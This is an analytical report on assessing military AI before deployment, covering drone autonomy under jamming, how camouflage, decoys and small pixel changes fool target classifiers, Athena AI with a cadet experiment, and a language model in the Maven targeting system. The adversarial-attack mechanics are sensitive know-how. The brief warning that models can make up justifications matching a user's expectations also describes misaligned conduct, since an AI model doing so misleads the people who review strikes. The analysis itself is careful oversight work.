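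It also changes who can stop an attack. CSIS reports that software which used to recognise targets at 300 metres now does so at about a kilometre in combat, and at up to two kilometres in good conditions. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in 18 seconds and two kilometres in two minutes. If the link fails just after the operator picks the target, nobody can call the drone off during that time. In two minutes, a bus could pull up beside a targeted truck. "The operator can abort at any time" is no longer true once the link is jammed, so a useful answer has to describe how the drone behaves with and without the link.

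Accounts differ on how much some drones decide for themselves. An analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment says in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* that every system now in use keeps people substantially involved, especially in choosing targets. The article lists the Hornet attack drone among those that can lock on to a chosen target. But Teslova's *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (2026) cites outside experts who say that Ukraine can launch Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away, where AI directs them onto military targets they find. Both accounts could be true if crews use the drone in different ways. Under the American directive's definitions, the first use is probably semi-autonomous and the second probably autonomous, so an approval that says only "Hornet" would omit the most important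 fact, which is how crews will use the drone.

An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight without a communications link could make a drone a threat to friendly troops or civilians.

### How quickly a hit rate can fall

The clearest figures on enemy adaptation are for a guided rocket rather than a drone. Ukraine's armed forces told researchers at RUSI, a British think tank, that nearly 70 per cent of their American-designed GMLRS rockets hit their targets in 2022, about 30 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8 per cent in 2025. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, which reports the research, attributes the fall to better Russian air defence.

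If each rocket hits or misses independently, a commander who wants a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit needs three rockets at the 2022 rate, nine at the next rate and 36 at the last. A planner in 2025 who relied on a form filled in honestly in 2022 would have sent less than a tenth of the rockets needed.

A current average can mislead too. The Institute for Science and International Security calculates that 17 per cent of the drones Russia launched at Ukraine in December 2025 hit something. The rate fell to 5 per cent in some attacks, particularly large ones deep into the country, and reached 40 to 50 per cent on days with 100 to 200 drones. Defences have kept changing since then. Molloy puts Ukraine's interception rate for Shahed-type attack drones at 92 per cent in May 2026. Yet UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* describes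 jamming over Kyiv that stops drones guided by satellite or radio but not those that guide themselves.

### How an enemy fools a classifier

An image classifier recognizes a tank by features that went with the label "tank" in its training images, perhaps a straight barrel, a track or a certain shadow. Camouflage hides those features. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that Russian crews cover their guns with netting, branches and logs, and often lower and bury the barrels between firings. The classifier may then produce no alert for an operator to check.

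Decoys reproduce the features that software uses to recognise a tank, and the enemy can choose how many to deploy. Suppose a classifier flags 90 per cent of real vehicles and half of all decoys. With 20 real vehicles and 60 decoys, it produces 18 correct flags and 30 false ones, so fewer than two flags in five are right. With another 60 decoys, fewer than one in four flags from the same software would be right. The Institute for Science and International Security's December figures suggest how common decoys are in the air. The hit rate was 17 per cent for all drones but 28 per cent for strike types, which implies that nearly two in five of the drones Russia launched were other types, such as decoys.

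An enemy can also alter an input by making many small changes that together shift the classifier's scores towards the wrong label. In the earlier example of a tractor, raw scores of 3 for "tank" and 1 for "truck" became 88 per cent tank. Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels and the gap between the two scores is a weighted sum of their brightness, with weights that average 0.02, ignoring sign. Changing each pixel's brightness by only 2 per cent of the full range, always in the harmful direction, moves the gap by 4 (10,000 × 0.02 × 0.02). "Truck" then leads by 2, and the software reports 88 per cent truck. A person might see no difference in the image. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes can add up in much the same way.

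An enemy in the field can rarely edit the camera's pixels, but can sometimes change the object being filmed. In a 2018 experiment, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. The classifier gave the sign the wrong label they had chosen in 84.8 per cent of the frames. Such attacks are much easier for someone who has the model or a close copy, which is another reason to worry about captured drones.

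Armed forces seldom publish comparable figures. One exception came in 2021, when the American air force general Daniel Simpson described an experimental target-recognition program. When given images from a different sensor and angle, with no enemy involved, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, while its own confidence was about 90 per cent. There is even less evidence from combat. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks on to an armoured vehicle, then swerves away at the last minute. The drone's lock-on mode reportedly had glitches at the time, so deception may not have been the cause.

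The developers are more optimistic. CSIS reports that recognition software can detect decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but that the models need constant updates from the battlefield as the enemy's tricks improve. The detection claim is believable for tricks already in the training data, but much less so for new ones. Recognising targets from further away may also make the software easier to fool. With the same camera, an object at two kilometres covers about 1/44 as many pixels as at 300 metres, so a decoy needs less detail.

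Workshop participants in Canberra wanted evaluators to test AI under serious enemy interference. For a classifier, that means separate scores for plain targets, camouflaged targets, decoys and altered objects, because a single average would hide the worst result.

### False emblems

Decoys and camouflage are lawful ruses of war under Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains Article 36. The treaty prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which means leading the adversary to believe that the law requires protection, with the intent to betray that belief. It separately prohibits improper use of the red cross and red crescent.

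Suppose a drone's software spares anything marked with a red cross. If the enemy paints one on an ammunition truck only to protect it, that is improper use of the emblem but probably not perfidy in the treaty's full sense. If gunmen ride past the drone in the marked truck and then open fire on the convoy, it very likely is perfidy. Devitt and colleagues call such disguises perfidy without drawing this distinction. The people who programmed the drone to spare ambulances did so because they trusted the emblem, so the attack betrays their confidence, although a lawyer might object that nobody can betray the confidence of a machine.

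Devitt and colleagues discuss a proposal for weapons that recognise a red cross and divert the strike. Such weapons might prevent some attacks like the one on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015. But an enemy could protect military targets by painting red crosses on them, and fighters in Iraq and Afghanistan have already used ambulances as car bombs. A reasonable compromise is for the software to hold fire and refer the target to a person. A drone that has lost its communications link should probably still divert, because bombing a hospital is irreversible and an ammunition truck spared by mistake can be attacked later.

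### Misuse by one's own side

Most misuse probably starts with people trying to do their jobs. For example, a unit with nothing else to send may take an approved drone somewhere new, where conditions differ from those it was tested in.

Software is also easy to reuse for another mission. According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies sell recognition and navigation software on small modules that fit many kinds of drone, and a crew can turn the same small drone into a bomber, a scout or a radio relay by swapping parts. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. This flexibility is intended in Ukraine and is a great advantage. But if an official approves a module for scouting and a mechanic fits it to a bomber, the approval no longer describes what the software does. The approval should therefore name the mission and the type of drone as well as the module.

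Crews can remove limits just as quickly. A crew that is missing targets may lower the software's confidence threshold for alerts, or turn off a boundary that keeps hindering its work. Each change may help at the time, but the next crew may not know about it.

Insiders are harder to guard against because they already have access. A technician could copy the model for a friend in another unit, or sell it. CSIS notes that encryption slows an enemy who captures a drone and tries to copy its software. It does little against an insider who holds the key. Locked rooms, separate accounts and a required second signature help more, but the draft Australian contractor's plan covered only protections inside the software. Some AI companies also restrict what armed forces may do with their models.

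### An answer in five fields

The table gives a sample answer for the convoy's scout drones, using invented figures. Misuse and enemy action have separate columns because almost no entry in one would work in the other.

| Field | Misuse: another unit copies the software | Enemy action: decoys and jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do it | A neighbouring unit that is short of scouts, or one of our technicians doing it a favour. Both have valid passwords. | Any force that has watched two or three convoys. It needs no access to our software. |
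| What would change | The software would search towns. We trained it on open roads and have no results for towns. | In 40 trial runs without decoys, the drones found the ambush 36 times. With six decoys they found it 22 times. |
| How we would notice | The software logs its position and the type of drone at each start. Someone outside the unit reads the logs weekly. We would not see a copy that never connects to our network. | Operators normally reject one warning in ten. More than one in four in a day suggests decoys. We would not notice a decoy that fools the operator too. |
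| What the system does then | Outside the approved area or on another type of drone, it shows video but gives no warnings. Any copy stops working after 30 days without renewal. | A drone that loses its link flies home by a stored route and does not turn back if the signal returns. The convoy halts until someone has checked the road. |
| Who can stop use | The commander of either unit, at once. The Accountable Officer can stop it everywhere. | The operator can switch off the warnings without asking. The convoy commander can ground the drones. |

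The admissions about what nobody would notice are the most useful part, because a commander can use them to decide where to put a person. The protections also have a drawback, since a unit cut off for 31 days would lose its software when it might need it most. Someone has to decide whether that is worse than an unauthorized person having a copy, and the answer may differ for a scout drone and an armed one.

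The table also shows why a ban on copying is not enough. If the neighbouring unit has to wait three months for permission, it will probably copy the software anyway. A two-day trial in the new setting would give the unit a reason to ask for permission.

### A list that goes out of date

One objection to pre-deployment checklists is that an adapting enemy makes them obsolete, and there is a lot of evidence for this. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst, told The Kyiv Independent that "any advantage you get is temporary". The Ukrainian officer with the jammers says his unit can lose the ability to bring down a type of drone overnight. One of Molloy's interviewees describes changes every week, and developers of long-range drones make major modifications every four to six weeks. If a review takes three months, the drone it approves may be two or three versions old.

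The objection that checklists quickly go out of date applies mainly to test results. An overnight change to the enemy's software will make a test score against last month's jammer obsolete, but it will not change who can ground the drones or the law on ambulances. A team can keep the parts that age quickly on one dated page and replace that page often.

The list should also name the events that reopen the review. For the convoy's drones, these might be:

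- A drone goes missing where the enemy could have recovered it.
- The unit moves to a new area, or wants to use the software for another task.
- Anyone changes the software, the camera or a safety limit.
- The enemy does something that was not in the trials.
- Results fall below a figure set in advance.

For the last event, suppose an attack drone should hit 70 per cent of the time, and the review reopens if it hits four times or fewer in ten launches. If the hit rate hasn't changed, chance alone will reopen the review about once in every 20 sets of ten launches. If the rate has dropped to 30 per cent, the review will reopen after the first ten launches about 85 per cent of the time. A unit that launches ten drones a week would have two or three false alarms a year, which seems acceptable for noticing such a drop within a week or two.

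While a review is reopened, the unit could keep using its drones under tighter limits, for example only with a working link, while someone runs a short trial. In Ukraine, grounding the drones could lead to more deaths than flying them with a known fault. Crews would also soon stop reporting problems if every report grounded their drones for a month.

Some changes, however, go unnoticed and so don't trigger a new review. The Predator crews could not tell from their screens that militants were watching the same video, and the Americans learned of it only because they captured a laptop. An approval therefore also needs an expiry date, after which someone has to recheck the old assumptions even if nothing seems wrong.

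## Athena AI: the Australian method applied and an experiment on labels

Athena AI is Australian software that warns an operator about people and objects that the law protects from attack. It searches video for signs of surrender or injury, non-combatants, and protected symbols such as a red cross. Unlike the imaginary command system in the Defence Science and Technology Group's study, Athena is a real product. Defence Connect reports that it grew out of a publicly co-funded project and has received several million dollars in investment and military orders.

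Athena is meant for situations that change quickly. For example, an officer who wants to strike a car driving through a city has to consider where the weapon will land and what it will do to the people and buildings nearby, and the answer may change every time the car passes a bus stop. Athena shows the operator an estimate of blast damage and a measure of confidence in its output.

### How the team built it

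Athena AI's development started with scenarios, according to the 2022 case study by Roberson and colleagues. A former legal officer of the Australian Defence Force supplied them, and academics, defence scientists and people from industry reviewed them. The scenarios described hard decisions made on limited intelligence and what the law of war requires people to consider. The team used them to plan the screen and work out which rules the software had to apply.

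The team then held workshops with philosophers, lawyers and human-factors specialists, who discussed how software could support the law of war and the rules of engagement, and what that would look like in code. The workshops produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The team reviews it every six months in light of the neural networks' performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons-review experts, but the six-item checklist has no such schedule.

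The team examined its data with the Data Ethics Canvas, an Open Data Institute worksheet that prompted engineers and military personnel to ask where the data came from, how it might be biased and what would happen if the system mislabelled something. The team recorded the risks in the project's ethical risk matrix. At every milestone it checked whether it had reduced each risk, removed it through a design choice or still had to monitor it.

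Athena began in 2018, and the team tried out its ethical and legal processes in workshops during 2019, before the Australian report came out in 2021. Some of the report's tools came from the project, so Athena is a weak test of the method.

### What changed, and what nobody measured

Roberson and colleagues credit the process with several changes. The team expanded the AI's training to reduce ethical risk. It can trace every neural network back to its training data, its settings and its results on footage not used to train it. The company also worked with a specialist firm, International Weapons Review, to prepare for an Article 36 review.

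These changes are evidence that the process affected the design, the second of the four levels at which a checklist can work. But the case study does not follow any single risk from discovery to repair, so it is hard to tell which changes a competent team would have made anyway. Version tracking and testing on unseen footage, for example, are normal practice in machine learning.

The case study contains no evidence about operators' decisions. The project had made "improved ethical decision making" a core performance indicator from the start, but the case study includes no figure for it, no error rate for Athena, and no comparison of operators working with and without Athena. The team left these matters to later testing, including an evaluation by the Defence Science and Technology Group.

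Six people wrote the case study, including Stephen Bornstein, who co-founded Athena AI, and Kate Devitt and Jason Scholz, who co-wrote the method. Five of the six worked for the company or for the research centre that helped design the software's legal and ethical support. They knew the project better than anyone else but had obvious reasons to judge it kindly. They also report that the reputation gained through the process brought the company more business, but that is weak evidence that the software helps anyone make better decisions.

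### The cadets' experiment

Researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra set out to measure how labels affect decisions. They began with a pilot at the Australian Defence Force Academy that used Athena (McLaughlin, 2023, *Gunning for an edge*). *The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield*, a poster on the pilot by Molloy, Huybers and colleagues (2023), notes that painting a weapon an unusual colour can sometimes make vision software fail. The pilot suggested that labels had some influence on moral decisions, but it had too many uncontrolled differences to be reliable.

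The larger follow-up took place in 2024, and the Australian Army published it as *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026). It tested 54 officer cadets in August and another 27 in September. Each cadet played a gunner 500 metres from a checkpoint, using a remotely controlled weapon to protect colleagues on foot. The gunner had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

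Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In half of them, a person in military or civilian clothing came out of a cabin with a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. In the other half, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The cadet could click to shoot or let the clip end. The researchers counted it as correct to shoot someone with a rifle or gun and to spare someone with a camera or phone.

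A third of the clips had correct text labels imitating Athena's, a third had wrong ones and a third had none. The labels made no difference in the August round. The researchers suspected that the video had been too clear for anyone to need them, so they darkened and blurred the clips for the September round. Cadets made the correct decision 77.6 per cent of the time with clear video and 69.4 per cent with degraded video, but the labels still had no significant effect.

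### Working through the regression

The researchers fitted four logistic regressions, one for each set of clips in each round. A logistic regression predicts the log-odds of a correct decision, meaning the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and negative log-odds mean that the cadet is more likely to be wrong. These are the estimates for the clear clips with the rifle or camera:

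| Term | Value it takes | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | always included | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Object | camera +1, rifle −1 | −1.72 | 0.18 |
| Clothing | civilian +1, military −1 | −0.27 | 0.15 |
| Correct label | compared with the average of the three label conditions | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| No label | compared with the same average | 0.14 | 0.21 |

For a person with a camera, averaged over clothing and labels, the log-odds of a correct decision are 0.84 − 1.72 = −0.88, or a probability of about 29 per cent, so cadets shot this person about seven times in ten. For a person with a rifle, the log-odds are 0.84 + 1.72 = 2.56, so cadets were right about 93 per cent of the time.

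The three label terms must add up to zero, so an incorrect label has a value of −0.14. The model implies that cadets spared the person with the camera 29 per cent of the time with a correct label, 32 per cent with no label and 27 per cent with an incorrect one. These differences are much smaller than the effect of the camera itself.

The paper's table of probabilities is consistent with the camera result. It gives a 32.14 per cent chance of a correct decision when the person has a camera, military clothing and an incorrect label. The terms for that case add up to −0.75, which also converts to a probability of 32 per cent.

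But that table seems to be wrong about labels. For the blurred clips with a rifle, it shows accuracy rising from 87 to 90 per cent when the label changes from incorrect to correct, whereas the paper's coefficients imply a fall to 84 per cent. Whoever made the table appears to have changed one of the two label terms and left the other set to "incorrect". The mistake does not affect the main finding, because the difference is not significant in either direction.

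The paper makes a more important mistake about how readily the cadets fired. Its text says that in the clear round cadets chose correctly 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 per cent of the time when they should have shot, and concludes that they hesitated to shoot. This cannot be right if cadets shot most of the people with cameras and nearly all of those with rifles. The percentages make sense if, as the figure's caption suggests, 96.1 per cent of the cadets' decisions to hold fire were correct and 68.9 per cent of their decisions to shoot were.

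On that reading, the cadets fired about 441 times in 648 clips, and about 137 of those shots hit someone unarmed. Their problem was shooting too readily. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the cadets' preference for their own judgement strengthens the case for keeping a human in the loop. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with this result.

### Effects the study cannot rule out

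"No significant effect" can mean that an effect is close to zero or that the study was too small to detect it. A 95 per cent interval helps to distinguish the two. For a correct label in the clear camera clips, the estimate of 0.00 and standard error of 0.21 give an interval from −0.41 to 0.41, but that estimate compares correct labels with the average of all three conditions. Comparing a correct label with an incorrect one is more useful.

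The paper does not give a standard error for that comparison. Since each kind of label was equally common, it should be roughly 1.73 (the square root of 3) times the standard error of a single label term. The table below uses this approximation. The last column adds each end of the interval to the model's estimate for an incorrect label.

| Clips | Correct minus incorrect label, in log-odds | Unarmed people spared with an incorrect label | Spared with a correct label | Range the data allow with a correct label |
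|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, camera | 0.14 (−0.57 to 0.85) | 27% | 29% | 17–46% |
| Blurred, camera | −0.27 (−1.31 to 0.77) | 20% | 16% | 6–35% |
| Clear, phone | 0.73 (−0.51 to 1.97) | 92% | 96% | 87–99% |
| Blurred, phone | −0.25 (−1.66 to 1.16) | 87% | 83% | 55–95% |

The study therefore doesn't rule out that correct labels saved many people, or that they made things worse. In the clear camera clips, correct labels might have raised the share of people spared from 27 to 46 per cent, and an army would want to know about an improvement that large. All four intervals include a difference of 0.69, which would mean that correct labels doubled the odds of a correct decision.

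Pooling the four estimates gives a narrower interval of −0.40 to 0.59, which just excludes a doubling. But pooling assumes that labels matter equally in all four settings, and the researchers ran the blurred round because they suspected otherwise.

Labels came closest to having an effect in the blurred camera clips, where the estimate for having no label was −0.55 with a standard error of 0.31. The model implies that cadets spared the person with the camera 9 per cent of the time when these clips had no label, compared with 16 per cent with a correct label and 20 per cent with an incorrect one. The −0.55 estimate is about 1.8 times its standard error, and so is the clothing effect in the clear clips, which the paper marks as significant. The paper's significance marks fit one-sided tests, and by that standard the no-label result should have been marked too. Under the usual two-sided test,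 neither result is significant. The four models contain eight label terms, so one result like this could easily be chance.

The models also can't show whether labels worked differently for armed and unarmed people, because each estimates a single label effect for both groups. The clothing estimate has the same problem. Taken literally, it means that civilian clothes made cadets less likely to spare a person with a camera, which would be strange. More likely, cadets were slower to shoot civilians with rifles, and the model applied the resulting drop in accuracy to everyone. Similarly, the word "camera" on the screen could have saved some people while the word "rifle" did nothing, and a single average would partly hide this. Adding one term to the model, to let the label effect differ between armed and unarmed people, would test for it.

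### Why the cadets may have ignored the labels

Half of the labels the cadets saw were wrong. With only two possible answers, the labels were no better than a coin toss, and a sensible cadet who noticed this would ignore them. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. According to a companion article by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, the researchers had also told the cadets beforehand that labels could be inaccurate.

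The researchers suggest that future experiments use labels that are right 80 per cent of the time. A cadet who blindly followed such labels would spare the person with the camera 80 per cent of the time instead of 29, but would shoot the person with the rifle 80 per cent of the time instead of 93. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the people approaching are armed. The real Athena might be right less often about the camera, which the researchers chose partly because its odd shape would be unfamiliar to software too.

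The setting also gave the cadets little reason to look for help. The same actors kept reappearing, only one person was approaching, and several participants found the clips slow. The cadets were not under fire, and mistakes had no consequences. Only four of the 81 had combat experience. The blurred round used different cadets from the clear one, so its results reflect the change of cadets as well as the blurring.

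Confidence may have mattered more than any of this. After each clip, the cadets overwhelmingly said they felt they had made the right decision, even when they were wrong. They were more confident in the blurred round, although they made more mistakes in it. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people trust their own eyes over unfamiliar technology. If so, labels do little for the people who most need them, because someone who confidently mistakes a camera for a weapon sees no reason to read the label.

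In the blurred round, most of the cadets' answers about correct labels described an effect on the decision (38 per cent positive, 25 per cent negative), but the regression models showed none. A project team that only asked operators whether a tool influenced them could therefore get the wrong answer.

### Two conclusions and a contrary experiment

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some of the ethical alarm about such tools is unwarranted, or at least premature, because people may not defer to them. They also conclude that some of the optimism may be unfounded, since a tool cannot reduce mistakes if nobody acts on it. Both conclusions are reasonable warnings against assuming an effect, but they are weaker as findings about Athena because the study used unreliable imitations and was too small to exclude useful effects.

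Another 2024 experiment found the opposite. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues showed participants eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. Participants then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. A talking robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, and the participant then made a final choice and decided whether to fire a missile.

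In the first of the two experiments, 135 participants changed their identification 58 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent. The published rates imply that people ended up right about nine times in ten when the robot's advice was correct and about one time in three when it was wrong. The difference is about 3 in log-odds, far outside all four intervals for the Australian cadets. So the cadets' study, though small, was large enough to rule out deference on this scale in its own setting.

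The cadets could see the person on the screen while they decided, but Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of a symbol shown for 0.65 seconds. Their initial confidence averaged 55 out of 100, and those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been more confident (66) than those who changed it (49). Holbrook's participants also never learned whether the robot had been right, whereas the cadets could see when a label was obviously wrong. A plausible reading of both studies is that people follow advice when they feel unsure and cannot check it. An intelligence analyst looking at a grainy picture of a distant compound may be closer to Holbrook's participants than to the cadets.

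What people hear about a tool's testing can also change how they use it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The cadets then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They changed it nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively as when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference.

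Kahn and colleagues take this as evidence of well-calibrated trust, partly because the cadets changed their answers less often than comparable members of the public (14 per cent of the time against 23). However, the cadets had also been right more often in practice rounds (77 per cent of the time against 52), so they had less to gain from switching. The descriptions were also unrelated to the quality of the advice, so cadets who trusted the "extensively tested" adviser more were responding to its description rather than to better advice. The experiment is encouraging for checklists because a written statement about testing can change what operators do, but a false or outdated statement could mislead them.

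### Later tests of Athena

In an interview in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge*, after the American company SightLine had bought Athena AI, Bornstein described the one reported test of Athena with its intended users. The Defence Science and Technology Group assessed the exercise. The participants were joint terminal attack controllers, the soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground. Civilians and other protected people changed roles during the scenario. Bornstein said using Athena led to "both faster and more lawful decisions".

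That would be the evidence missing from the 2022 case study, and testing trained controllers with the real software is much better than testing cadets with imitation labels. But Bornstein was speaking as an executive of the company that sells the software, and he gave no figures. The defence science group does not appear to have published the results. In a product sheet, Athena AI (2023) had already advertised better compliance with the law and less mental strain for operators.

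Other trials do not fill the gap. The US Marine Corps tried the company's route-planning software for ground robots over three months, according to Defence Connect, but that is a different product. *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) describes a project on autonomous systems in ethically difficult situations, which DARPA funded in January 2025 and Arizona State University is running with the University of New South Wales. The project's benchmarks may show how well a machine handles such situations, but an operator can still ignore the machine, however well it performs.

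A short report on the controllers' exercise would be more useful to an official deciding whether to approve Athena than another 70-page framework. It would need to cover how many controllers took part, how often Athena mislabelled someone, how many protected people the controllers chose to strike with and without the software, and how many lawful targets they let go.

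## Language models in the Maven Smart System, 2026

By most accounts, the US military used a large language model in its war with Iran in 2026, inside a targeting platform called the Maven Smart System. A large language model is software trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. Athena AI has one main job, so an official can work out what a trial of it should measure. A large language model will attempt almost any job a user can describe, which makes all four of the checklist's questions harder to answer.

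### From drone video to war planning

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have software label objects in drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined its early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced, though that alone does not show that the software caused the increase.

The American company Palantir built the Maven Smart System under a contract worth $1.3 billion. The system puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies targets and recommends weapons (Military Times, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, 2026). *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an American army corps used it to do the targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. In March 2026 the Pentagon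 made the system a "programme of record", a status meant to secure its funding (*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*).

Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, was a late addition to Maven. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, lists it as available for classified work from November 2024, through Amazon and Palantir. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026) describes Claude as Maven's "brain". That is probably an exaggeration, because Maven was recognising objects and combining data before it included Claude. But it shows how much the name "Maven" now covers. An approval that listed only "Maven" could refer to an image classifier, a map, a planning tool or a chatbot.

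### What is known about Claude's part

Official statements do not establish what Claude did in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools could turn hours or days of work into seconds and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The Pentagon has also argued in court about Claude's place in its information systems, so it undoubtedly used the model.

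*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

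The number of targets Claude actually proposed can only be inferred. Former officials quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) say that fixed military sites usually come from a list Central Command has kept for decades. "Generating" 1,000 targets may therefore have meant mostly sorting and ranking sites that people had chosen years earlier.

### The school in Minab

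On 28 February, the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 walls separated it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and play markings. The American targeting database still listed the school as a military site.

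The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but unnamed officials described it to Bloomberg, whose account the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They said that an analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main database. Staff later entered the site into Maven under its old label, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. According to the officials, some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain where that expectation came from. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting its faults, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

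A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission blamed a reckless failure to update the intelligence and verify the target. The article reports no finding about AI. The US government rejected the mission's report.

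Albergotti's sources blame people, and point out that software comparing old and new satellite images, or even an internet search, might have found the school. This is compatible with the officials' account. People let the record go out of date, Maven passed it on quickly, and some of the staff assumed that the software was doing a check that nobody had assigned to it. There is no public evidence that Claude in particular handled this target. In October, General David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, said that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is likely, but it does not establish what that person had been able to check.

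### One model, many contexts

The checklist's first question is where and against whom the system will operate. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, set out an AI strategy that included giving three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models at every level of classification. An accurate answer to the question about context would therefore have to cover every setting in which the department works.

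Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a report from CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offer a better starting point. They want commanders to ask how well defined and understood a system's scope is, and which uses are appropriate and inappropriate. They describe four warning signs:

- The setting differs from the training data. A model trained to spot flooded buildings in Houston may fail in Russia.
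- The system makes predictions about people, which have no physical laws behind them.
- The system is so flexible that nobody has fixed its limits.
- The question has no certain answer, such as what the enemy will do next.

A general-purpose chatbot can show all four in one afternoon. Probasco and colleagues are particularly worried about products sold as an all-purpose "battle buddy", because operators will use them for tasks on which nobody has tested them.

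In their most useful example, a model that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer may be unsuitable for a senior commander, who lacks the background to notice an invented or missing fact. This could be true even if the model, the reports and the summary were identical. An answer about context therefore has to include who will read the output as well as where.

The description of the context should also cover the data. Probasco and colleagues ask how often anyone updates it, which bears directly on the fault in Minab. Targeting officials had used satellite images that were seven years old, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which cites The New York Times. "Iran, fixed military sites" would have described the context correctly without revealing the age of the images.

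### The user's request sets the type of decision

A project team can describe the decisions that a missile-warning system supports because the designers chose them, but each user of a language model chooses what to use it for. A targeting officer might ask one to translate an intercepted message, then to rank 200 sites by importance, and then to draft the legal justification for striking one of them. The translation supports no particular decision. If the force can strike only 100 sites that day, the ranking largely determines which ones it strikes. The legal justification comes just before a strike, which nobody can reverse.

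The legal draft is the most troubling of these, if the press account is right, because asking for a justification assumes that the strike is justified. Probasco and colleagues warn that language models can make up reasons that match what the user expects, and that such explanations make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. A lawyer who gets a fluent case for the strike also starts from that case. If the same model ranked the site and wrote the justification, the justification is hardly an independent check on the ranking. It would be safer to have the model draft the argument against the strike too, and to hide the ranking from the lawyer.

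The January strategy includes uses of AI beyond giving advice. One of its seven lead projects develops AI agents, software that carries out a series of steps by itself, for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. A model approved for ranking targets might later be used as an agent that sends the order to a launcher. It would then no longer be a decision-support system, even if nobody had changed the model.

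### A thousand targets in a day

Central Command has not published how many people checked the targets. If 20 people, the size of the army corps' team, each worked a 12-hour day, they would have 240 hours in total, or about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Kane and Chaudhry cite a recent book on Project Maven for a pace of 5,000 targets in a day, which would leave less than three minutes for each.

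This probably overstates the problem for fixed sites, which staff can check in the months before a war. Extra minutes of review probably would not have been enough in Minab. The school had operated openly for years, but a reviewer with an hour and only the old image might well have approved the target.

The number of mistaken strikes depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. Suppose 130 of 13,000 proposed targets, or 1 per cent, are wrong. If reviewers catch nine in ten of these errors, 13 mistaken strikes remain. If they catch only half because they assume that the software has already checked, 65 remain. Automation bias would then have caused 52 more mistaken strikes without any change in the software's accuracy.

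A useful answer to the question about people would therefore list what the software does not check. For Maven in February, whether the intelligence was current would have been near the top of that list. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some. The feature is an improvement, but it may also encourage reviewers to look less carefully, so someone should measure how many outdated records it misses.

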